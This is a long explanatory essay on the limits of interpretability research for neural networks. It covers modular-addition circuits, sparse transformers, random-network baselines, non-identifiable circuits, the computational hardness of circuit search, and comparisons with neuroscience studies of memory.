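With frequency 14 alone, 15 would score almost as high as 7. The other waves don't all give 15 a high score, so its total is much lower. No wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores over all inputs and answers. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple single-frequency formula explains over 85% of each neuron's variation. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. Removing everything except the five waves from the scores cut the loss by 70%.

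That leaves 79 neurons and 5% of the variation in scores unexplained. The network does better when researchers delete the part of its scores that the formula leaves out, so that part looks more like noise than a missing piece of the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues reasonably say they fully reverse engineered the algorithm, but this is a weaker claim than explaining every parameter.

Other researchers later found that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms for the same task, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Networks with only an MLP layer used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 here, while one-layer transformers used three to eight. An explanation of one trained network may therefore not hold for another that gives the same answers.

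The wave method is also hard to apply to other kinds of arithmetic. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes it as specific to modular addition and studies a more general version that covers operations such as combining permutations. But *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, listed by the research programme MATS, found structure in networks trained on such operations that earlier explanations had missed. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some operations have no neat algorithm to find.

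*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that fully understanding how transformers perform even addition remains challenging, particularly in theory. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses exactly how a network uses its waves and why training reliably produces them, which were still open questions. It offers answers for two-layer networks without attention.

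### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can make a network easier to explain by changing how they train it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models that predict Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

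They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right option a probability of about 86%. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

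The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the answer.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues realised that this should fail on long lists, because two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it predicted a mistake that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

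For a model with a fixed total number of parameters, setting more of them to zero makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They say sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to be as capable as the best models.

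Researchers have also explained only a small share of each model. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. Only some of the neurons in these circuits had the same meaning across all the training text.

In 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule $f$ that describes those places. One weight, for example, mattered mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied:

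$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ applies. A rule passed if it undid at least 75% of the damage, its opposite undid no more than 25%, and it covered at most half of the text. It also had to keep working on new text.

By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in another sparse model had a reliable explanation, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Part of this gap may arise because single weights in ordinary models have so little effect that there is hardly anything to explain. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does, yet about 85% of the nonzero weights in the most readable model still failed it.

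Besides sparse weights, Barez and colleagues list training for sparse features and sparse attention, and changing the basic operations a network performs. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (2026) reports a proof that tiny recurrent networks can become exact logic machines, and says the usual training objective prevents this. Bryon Aragam of the University of Chicago's business school, quoted in Robinson's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* (2026), thinks one can "build the biggest, deepest neural network and still have interpretability baked in". The method Robinson describes adds a small module to an existing model, with separate controls for concepts such as colour. It could make those concepts easier to adjust while leaving most of what the model knows unexplained.

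### What changes when the task is remembering facts

One formula covers all 12,769 questions the addition network can answer, whereas no formula covers a million unrelated birthdays. But the addition network began by memorising too. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the possible sums, and for a long time it could answer those and few others. It then gradually developed the wave method. Weight decay, a part of training that pushes a network's weights towards zero, eventually removed the memorised answers because the wave method produced the same answers with smaller weights.

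Nanda and colleagues explained the wave method but not how the network had stored the 3,800 or so memorised sums. They measured memorisation by removing the five key waves and testing how well the network still did on its training examples. A language model can't replace arbitrary facts with a rule, as this network did with its sums, so it has to keep its memorised answers.

The methods could still help to explain how a model looks facts up. Suppose researchers want to prove that a model answers a million questions correctly in any of 1,000 wordings. Testing every combination would take a billion runs. If they could prove that the wording makes no difference, they would need only a million, much as Gross and colleagues avoided checking every list. They could not reduce the number much further for unrelated facts, because showing that one answer is correct does not show that another is. Elhelo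 and colleagues found that models use different parts for different question formats, which suggests that even the reduction to a million would be hard to achieve.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, is more hopeful about explaining large models. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and he compares neural networks to puzzles in mathematics and physics that people eventually solved. His plan also requires that finding an explanation for a behaviour not be much harder than finding the behaviour through training, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers.

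Readable networks would help if people were willing to use them in place of ordinary ones. Sparse connections could reveal how a model stores facts, which Google DeepMind could not work out for facts about which sport an athlete plays. But so far, the three circuits that Gao and colleagues explained by hand all depend on something earlier in the prompt, such as an opening quotation mark, so they don't show how a sparse model recalls a fact that isn't in the prompt.

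Sparse models may also store much less knowledge than ordinary ones. Ordinary models have been measured to store 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a sparse model with 10 million nonzero parameters would store about 400,000 facts of 50 bits each, compared with 320 million for an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters. The rate could be higher in a sparse model, because the positions of the nonzero weights also carry information. Gao and colleagues have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones to explain existing models, using learned maps to translate activations between the two. Their results are preliminary, and any explanation found this way would depend on how accurate the maps are.

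## How can we tell a true explanation from a false one?

Gross and colleagues could check their explanations of small networks by using them in proofs. For large language models, researchers have to rely on weaker tests, such as whether a probe reads a concept accurately or whether a feature's description predicts when the feature is active. An explanation can do well on these tests and still be wrong about what the model learned.

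*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which interpretability methods gave misleading results. The title refers to a brain-imaging study whose standard analysis seemed to find social emotions in a dead fish. Many of the cases come from applying an interpretability method to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any rich structure the method finds there can't come from training.

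### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and others, who randomised an image classifier's weights and found that maps of the pixels behind its decisions could still look plausible. Other researchers found that probes trained on language representations from randomised networks were surprisingly accurate.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They picked 100 features at random from each SAE and had a language model describe each feature from text that activated it. The language model was then given passages with some words marked and had to decide, from the description alone, whether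 those were the words that activated the feature.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different vector every time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The control suggests why random networks score so well. A random network still gives the token "Paris" the same starting vector every time, and its layers may scramble that vector without destroying it. An SAE can then learn a feature that is active on "Paris", and "the word Paris" will be a true description of that feature. But the description's high score is not evidence that the SAE found something the model learned. A feature tied to one word also does little to explain how a model connects Paris with France.

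Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers only in trained models, as one would expect if the features there stood for more abstract concepts. Description scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model. SAE features in trained models may therefore be real, but a high average score is weak evidence that they are. Korznikov and colleagues got a similar result when they kept parts of the SAE random instead of the model.

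### A stricter comparison than guessing

Researchers often compare a probe with guessing. Méloux and colleagues propose comparing it with the same kind of probe trained on many randomised versions of the network. If $T$ is the probe's score and $B$ is the number of random networks, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \ge T_{\text{real}}}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 100 random networks match the real network's score, then $\hat{p}$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, which misses the usual 0.05 standard for statistical significance. Twenty random networks are enough to meet the standard if none matches the real network's score, because 1/21 is about 0.048.

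They tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

| What the probe reads | Model | Compared with simple baselines | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer reliably better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Large advantage | Only the middle layers reliably better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Much better even before the first layer | Reliably better by the final layers |

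BERT may still represent something about sentiment despite the first result. A review that contains "awful" is probably negative, and a probe may detect that word even after random layers have scrambled its vector. Doing better than guessing is too easy a test because much of the information was already in the text.

The third result bears on Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a probe can read a place's coordinates from Llama-2. In the much smaller Pythia model, the token vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had run. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and trained layers did better than random layers by a modest but reliable margin. Token vectors are parameters, so the model does store this geographic information. But a probe's success at a later layer is weak evidence that earlier layers retrieved it.

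This kind of check can take little compute. Shuffling the labels or randomising a single block requires at most one extra run of the model on the same data, though testing SAEs also requires training a new dictionary each time. The check can rule out random computation as the source of a result, but it can't distinguish between two explanations of a trained network that both pass.

### Two correct circuits for one task

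The logic function "exclusive or" takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here is a network that computes it with four neurons:

$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(a-b), \quad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(b-a), \quad n_3 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \quad n_4 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

It outputs 1 if the total $n_1 + n_2 + n_3 - 2n_4$ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The last two columns give the total when one pair of neurons is set to zero:

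| $a, b$ | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | $n_4$ | Total | Total with only $n_1, n_2$ | Total with only $n_3, n_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 together give the right output for every input, as do neurons 3 and 4, and neither pair works if one of its neurons is removed. Yet the pairs suggest different algorithms, since neurons 1 and 2 check for "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$", while neurons 3 and 4 check for "at least one, but not both". A researcher who found only the first pair would report a perfectly faithful circuit of minimal size but miss half of what the network does.

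Statisticians call a question non-identifiable if several answers fit the available kind of evidence equally well, no matter how much of it they collect. A preference for simple explanations doesn't always settle such a question. Méloux and colleagues prove this for a small network in which two neurons each copy the input and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The neurons are interchangeable, so no standard of simplicity could favour an explanation that uses one over an explanation that uses the other.

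Trained networks have the same problem as designed ones. Méloux and colleagues draw on an earlier study from 2025, in which Méloux and others trained tiny networks on logic functions and listed every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour of a single network. The researchers could also read one circuit as several combinations of logic gates, because an activation is a number and its logical meaning depends on which values one counts as "true". They then started from an algorithm and searched for it in the network. Several algorithms fitted, and one algorithm could fit in several places.

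We can tell the candidates apart by changing individual neurons. If we give the exclusive-or network the input 1, 0 and force $n_4$ to 1, its value when both inputs are 1, the total falls from 2 to 0 and the output changes. Someone who thought only neurons 1 and 2 mattered would have predicted no change. Similarly, forcing $n_1$ to 1 on the input 1, 1 changes the output in a way that neurons 3 and 4 can't account for. Only an explanation that includes all four neurons predicts every such change, so the only explanation that passes the stricter test is that the network uses both methods at once.

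Nobody can try every intervention on a language model. Hochman and colleagues found backup paths for most facts, so an explanation that gives a single path from Angela Merkel to "German" may leave out others. Some backup paths may also operate only in certain contexts, and Méloux and colleagues say that how to find the interventions that would expose them is an open problem.

### An algorithm that fits any network

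Forcing $n_4$ to the value it has on another input is an *interchange intervention*. Researchers use such interventions to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm, an approach called causal abstraction. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first working out the state. To test it, a researcher needs an *alignment map* $\phi$, which translates the model's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to stand for the state. The test goes like this:

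1. Run the model on the question about Dallas and on one about Oakland, and translate both sets of activations with $\phi$.
2. In the Dallas run, replace the "state" coordinates with those from the Oakland run.
3. Translate back with $\phi^{-1}$ and let the model finish.
4. Check whether it gives the answer the algorithm would give, which is "Sacramento".

The share of swaps that turn out as the algorithm predicts is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

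Most researchers have used linear maps for $\phi$, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\phi$ can be as complicated as one likes, then under fairly weak assumptions some map will align any network perfectly with any algorithm for its task. The assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations, and that the right activations could make the remaining layers produce any possible output.

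A sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. If every input produces different activations, the map can identify the input, calculate what the algorithm would do with it, and select activations that lead to that output. The map then contains the algorithm, whether or not the network does.

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on real networks. On the task about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, the maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a simpler task, deciding whether things are equal, earlier researchers had found that the first layer was the easiest to align with their algorithms. With more flexible maps this difference between layers disappeared, so a conclusion about where a network carries out a step can depend on the choice of map.

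Requiring $\phi$ to be linear avoids these results, but only by assuming that models encode information linearly, which may be false for some facts. Hernandez and colleagues, for example, found no linear method that could reproduce GPT-J's answers about companies' chief executives. With a linear map, researchers might miss such knowledge, but with a flexible enough map, they could seem to find it in a model that doesn't have it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

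Their own experiments suggest a partial solution. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map a model needs may be more informative than the score. Comparing trained networks with random ones would also help. If a map of a given complexity succeeds on a trained network but not on random ones, its success at least depends on something the network learned.

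### Stating the question first

Barez and colleagues note growing calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and that evidence could refute. Méloux and colleagues propose a way to get there. Before starting, researchers should decide which questions $q$ to ask about the model, which explanations $e$ to consider, and how to measure the error $D$ of an answer. The total error of an explanation is then

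$$L(e) = \underset{q}{\text{average}}\ D\big(\text{the model's true answer to } q,\ \text{the answer } e \text{ predicts}\big)$$

The questions can include interventions, which force values inside the network. For the exclusive-or network, if the questions cover only the outputs for the four inputs, six of the 16 possible sets of neurons have zero error: the two pairs, three sets of three, and the whole network. Adding questions about forced values leaves only the whole network. When some explanation answers every question perfectly, as here, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it.

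If even the best explanation has a large error, the researchers were considering the wrong kind of explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest using this test to check whether linear features adequately describe a model. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers should report all of them and how much the result varies between datasets and training runs.

With this approach, we can also catch claims that go beyond what was measured. For example, causal tracing measures how much restoring a hidden state affects the model's output, but Hase and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

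A researcher could choose the questions to suit a favourite explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept this objection and ask only that researchers report their choice so that readers can judge it. Others may blame the failures on particular methods and expect better methods to fix them. Many of the fixes so far, such as limiting the complexity of probes and adding random baselines, are themselves statistical, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The proposal isn't meant for exploratory work, in which researchers are still looking for hypotheses to test.

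### How hard is it to find a circuit?

The exclusive-or network has only 16 sets of neurons to try. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at each word position, which allows roughly $10^{757}$ sets of 200. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether any method could find the right set without a nearly exhaustive search. They analysed networks made only of MLP layers.

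Many versions of the problem have no quick solution method if standard conjectures are true. Finding the smallest circuit that preserves a network's output is NP-hard, so a quick method for it would give a quick way to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible (the P versus NP question). Other versions are harder still. Counting the circuits that work is #P-hard, and some versions are $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, which makes them at least as hard as problems that ask whether some choice holds up against every possible challenge.

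Looking only for small circuits often doesn't help. Several versions of the problem are W[1]-hard, so the computing time probably can't be kept manageable even when a quantity such as the circuit's size is small. Many versions are also hard to solve approximately.

A more modest goal is to find a working circuit that contains at least one indispensable neuron. A computer can do this quickly by removing neurons one at a time and stopping just before the output changes. In the exclusive-or network, the circuit still works without $n_3$, but removing $n_1$ next breaks it. The method would therefore return $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_4$, even though the circuit doesn't need $n_4$.

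Hardness results in computer science have needed re-examining since October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables $n$. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. For example, an exponent of $\sqrt{n}$ would reduce $2^{10{,}000}$ steps to $2^{100}$.

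The hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues don't assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. NP-hardness, #P-hardness and $\Sigma_2^p$-hardness rule out a quick method if P and NP differ, which is still an open question. W[1]-hardness relies on a separate conjecture, which the hypothesis would have implied. The refutation of the hypothesis removes some of the support for that conjecture but doesn't show that the conjecture is false. Researchers can no longer use the hypothesis to conclude that a hard search must take exponential time.

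The new algorithms won't speed up circuit searches in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers every puzzle that could fit in a computer's memory.

This kind of hardness also concerns the worst case. It means that no quick method works on every network. The proofs use networks built to encode other hard puzzles, and networks trained on text may be much easier to search. Arora and colleagues found their circuit for verb agreement using only a fast approximation, though they did not show that it was the smallest. Similarly, software solves many large logic puzzles from engineering, even though these are NP-hard in general. But nobody has proved that trained networks are easy to search, so a small circuit may still exist when a search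 fails.

### What each limit rules out

These limits are of different kinds, and none of them makes a full explanation impossible:

| Limit | Kind | A full explanation? | A unique explanation? | A cheap search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random networks can score as well as trained ones | Statistical | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible, but the results need a comparison |
| Several circuits pass the same test | Logical | Still possible | Ruled out under that test, though more interventions may restore it | Still possible |
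| A flexible map can fit any algorithm | Logical | Still possible | Ruled out unless researchers restrict the map | Still possible |
| Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard | Computational | Still possible | Still possible | Ruled out as a guarantee for every network, if P and NP differ |

Researchers can also inspect every number in a model and repeat any intervention under identical conditions, which few other scientists can do with what they study. They can therefore always gather more evidence, though doing so takes more work.

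For stored facts, the most important practical problem is probably that several circuits can pass the same test, because removing a dangerous fact from a model requires finding every path to it.

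## What does the study of the brain lead us to expect?

Neuroscientists have been trying to find stored memories for about a century. Much like interpretability researchers, they remove part of a system, record its activity, or activate it artificially. Their results give some idea of how much each method can reveal about a system that acquired its knowledge through learning.

### Lashley's search for a memory trace

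Early in the twentieth century, the German zoologist Richard Semon coined the word *engram* for the lasting physical change that an experience leaves in an organism. According to *The Emergent Engram*, he left the definition loose because physiologists didn't yet know enough to make it more precise.

The American psychologist Karl Lashley looked for engrams in rats. He taught rats the way out of a maze, damaged parts of their cortex (the outer layer of the brain), and tested whether they still knew the route. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* describes an experiment on 19 rats with damage to 14% to 50% of the cortex. The location of the damage made no apparent difference. If one spot held the route, damage there should have erased it, and damage elsewhere should have done little harm. Lashley concluded that memories are spread throughout the cortex, which he called the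 principle of mass action.

In 1950, after 33 years of this work, Lashley wrote that he sometimes felt "the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible." The encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)* also includes his next thought, that learning does sometimes occur in spite of the evidence.

A maze was a poor test of where a memory is stored, because a rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch or a memory of its own movements, and may cope with the loss of any one of these. Tests of language models could have the same problem. Elhelo and colleagues found that models use largely separate parts to answer different formats of question about the same fact. A researcher who mixed the formats in one test might conclude that the fact was stored throughout the model, even if each format relied on a small set of parts. Lashley also damaged only the cortex, while later researchers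 found that the hippocampus, a structure beneath it, is essential for forming many new memories.

*Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) distinguishes Lashley's conclusion that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex from his conclusion that a memory is not an isolated connection between an input and an output. The second conclusion has a close parallel in language models, where several layers usually have to process a name before the model can answer a question about it. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* draws a similar conclusion from brain lesions, that memory depends on connected circuits working together.

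### A cell that responds to Halle Berry

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported results that seemed to suggest a single neuron can represent a specific person. They recorded from about 1,000 neurons and small groups of neurons in eight epilepsy patients while the patients looked at pictures. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in and around each patient's hippocampus to find the source of their seizures. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman, and her written name. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

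The brain probably uses many neurons to represent each person it knows, rather than one. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found dozens of highly selective responses in a region with roughly a billion neurons. If only one of those neurons stood for each person, recording from 1,000 neurons and showing 100 people would give about one chance in 10,000 of finding even one match. A follow-up analysis estimated that something like a million neurons respond to each familiar person or object, and that each of these neurons responds to dozens of different things. A neuron can still seem to respond to only one person, because a patient who sees 100 pictures will rarely see the other things that neuron responds to.

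The Barack Obama neuron that Yona and colleagues studied in Qwen2.5-7B looks like a concept cell, and it seems to identify Obama while later layers supply the details. The Halle Berry cell may have a similar role. It responds to her face and name, which shows that it takes part in recognising her, but not that it holds the titles of her films.

### Switching on a memory with light

*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* reviews experiments that come closer to activation patching. In 2012, researchers in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT altered mice so that any neurons active in part of the hippocampus during a chosen period would start making a light-sensitive protein. During that period, they gave the mice mild shocks in a box. When they later moved the mice to a different box, which the mice had no reason to fear, and shone light on the neurons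 containing the protein, the mice froze, a typical fear response.

A year later, the laboratory labelled neurons that were active while mice explored a harmless box, then reactivated them while shocking the mice elsewhere. The mice later froze in the first box, although they had never been shocked there.

These experiments show that activating a small set of neurons is enough to trigger recall, but they don't show that the memory is stored in those neurons. Most neuroscientists think lasting memories depend on the connections between neurons, which correspond to a model's parameters. The light used in the experiments changes the neurons' activity, which corresponds to the model's activations. Causal tracing has the same limitation, since the states it identifies are almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

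In 2015, the Tonegawa laboratory trained mice to associate a box with shocks, then gave them a drug that stops connections between neurons from strengthening in the usual way. The mice no longer froze when they returned to the box, but they did freeze when light activated the neurons that had been labelled during training. Some trace of the memory had survived, although the box no longer triggered it. Language models can similarly fail a direct question about a fact that they can reproduce in another context, so in both cases failure to recall something is weak evidence that it is gone.

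### A microprocessor with every wire in view

Each of these experiments observed or controlled only a small part of a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete data would be enough to understand a system. They used one that engineers already understand, the 6502 chip found in early home computers. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect. A simulation based on their map is accurate enough to run old video games, and it gives the state of every transistor at every moment.

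Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and applied standard methods from neuroscience. They knew what a good answer would look like. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using small stores called registers and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit consists of adders, the adders of logic gates, and the gates of transistors. None of the methods recovered this design:

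| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,560 removals stop all three games, 1,565 stop none, and the other 385 stop one or two | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors seem tuned to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
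| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products |
| Reduce all the activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | The signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The dead salmon study showed that an analysis can find a pattern where there is no activity. Here the patterns came from a working computer, but most of them were still misleading or irrelevant.

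The transistor removals are the clearest warning for research on stored facts. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is probably part of something general, such as an adder, that the other games don't depend on. The game's program is stored on a cartridge outside the processor, whereas a language model's parameters hold both the general machinery and the facts. An ablation might therefore remove a fact or break machinery used to recall it. The best recent studies, such as the one by Yona and colleagues, check for such damage by testing other facts as well.

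Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they made the task harder than necessary. They simulated only the start of each game, and they say that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they compare prompts that differ in one word. The study shows that standard methods can fail even with complete data, but it doesn't show that better experiments would also fail. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using artificial networks as another way to find out which methods work.

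### Wiring maps of a worm, a fly and a mouse

In 1986, John White and colleagues published a map of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The map helped researchers find out how the worm backs away from a touch, which they were studying by destroying individual neurons with a laser. But it didn't show how strong each connection was, or whether the connection excited or inhibited the next neuron. In 2023, researchers at Princeton University activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also signal to each other with molecules that travel outside the mapped connections.

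In 2024, an international team published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation, adding predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The simulation correctly identified neurons that respond to sugar and make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. It succeeded on a short, largely inborn pathway from taste to movement, but the map doesn't show what the fly had learned, because its images show only roughly how strong each connection is.

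A 2025 map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of its brain, contains some 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. Before mapping the tissue, researchers recorded tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. This let them show that neurons that respond to similar visual features are more likely to connect, but nobody can yet read a memory from the map.

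A language model's parameters supply much of what these maps lack, because they give the exact strength and sign of every connection. The worm is therefore a weaker precedent for failure than people sometimes suggest. The microprocessor is a stronger precedent, because its map allowed a perfect simulation but still didn't explain how the chip worked.

### Three levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr, working with Tomaso Poggio, distinguished three levels for understanding a system. The *computational* level is the problem the system solves, the *algorithmic* level is the steps and representations it uses, and the *implementation* level is how its parts carry out those steps. The parts are neurons and synapses in a brain, and parameters and activations in a language model.

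| Level | Network that adds modulo 113 | Language model that names a capital |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113 | Continue the text, which here requires the capital of France |
| Algorithmic | Turn the numbers into positions on circles, combine them, and compare the result with each possible answer | Process the country's name, retrieve facts about it, and move the right one to the last position |
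| Implementation | Researchers have formulas for most of the neurons | Nobody can say in full how the parameters link France with Paris |

Understanding a system completely at one level doesn't mean we understand it at the others. A brain's wiring map and a model's published weights both describe the implementation. Likewise, knowing that a small network computed "exclusive or" didn't settle which algorithm it used, since it computed the answer in two ways at once.

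Information from different levels can still be combined. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network with the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and trained its unknown values to detect motion. The trained network reproduced many responses that other laboratories had recorded from real fly neurons. Neither the wiring nor the task alone would have been enough to predict these responses. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues for using this kind of framework from neuroscience in interpretability.

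### Explaining how a network learned

Konrad Kording, who also co-wrote the microprocessor study, and Timothy Lillicrap doubt that there is always a useful algorithmic level to find. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, they compare tic-tac-toe with Go. A player needs only three rules to never lose at tic-tac-toe, even though there are 255,168 possible games. No short list of rules is enough for Go, because however many a player learns, the remaining ones still matter a great deal. This is why books have never fully captured how to play it.

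Lillicrap and Kording expect broadly capable networks, and brains, to be at least as hard to summarise as Go, because the world is full of arbitrary detail. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that one famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle. They therefore recommend explaining a network by its architecture, training objective, learning rule and data source. This description fits on a few pages, and an engineer can use it to build a different network. They would like neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

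Temperature and pressure predict a lot about a gas, even though nobody can list the position of every atom. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the brain can't be summarized in the same way, because atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of events going back to birth. The parameters that store facts in a language model are more like brain cells, so averaging over them would lose the facts.

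Their approach explains why models recall common facts better than rare ones, and it suggests why models may fail questions that reverse a fact they learned. But it can't identify which parameters to change to remove a fact. It can also miss differences between networks trained on the same task. For example, some changes in training settings lead networks to do modular addition in different ways.

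Training doesn't always produce a mass of detail that can't be compressed. When a network that has memorised its examples suddenly begins to generalise, its internal complexity usually falls, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is therefore stronger for arbitrary facts than for knowledge that follows a rule. In 2019, they could say that no available method gave a good understanding of GPT-2. Researchers have since traced several steps of factual recall in that model, though not the lookup itself. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may one day understand such networks, or that only a future AI will.

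### What model researchers can do that neuroscientists can't

The best reason to expect faster progress with models than with brains is that researchers have better access to them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that researchers can precisely measure, replicate and manipulate both a model's internal operations and its training history. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded about one in a million of the neurons in the brain region they studied. If a model's weights are public, anyone can read all of its neurons, repeat a prompt exactly, and undo an ablation.

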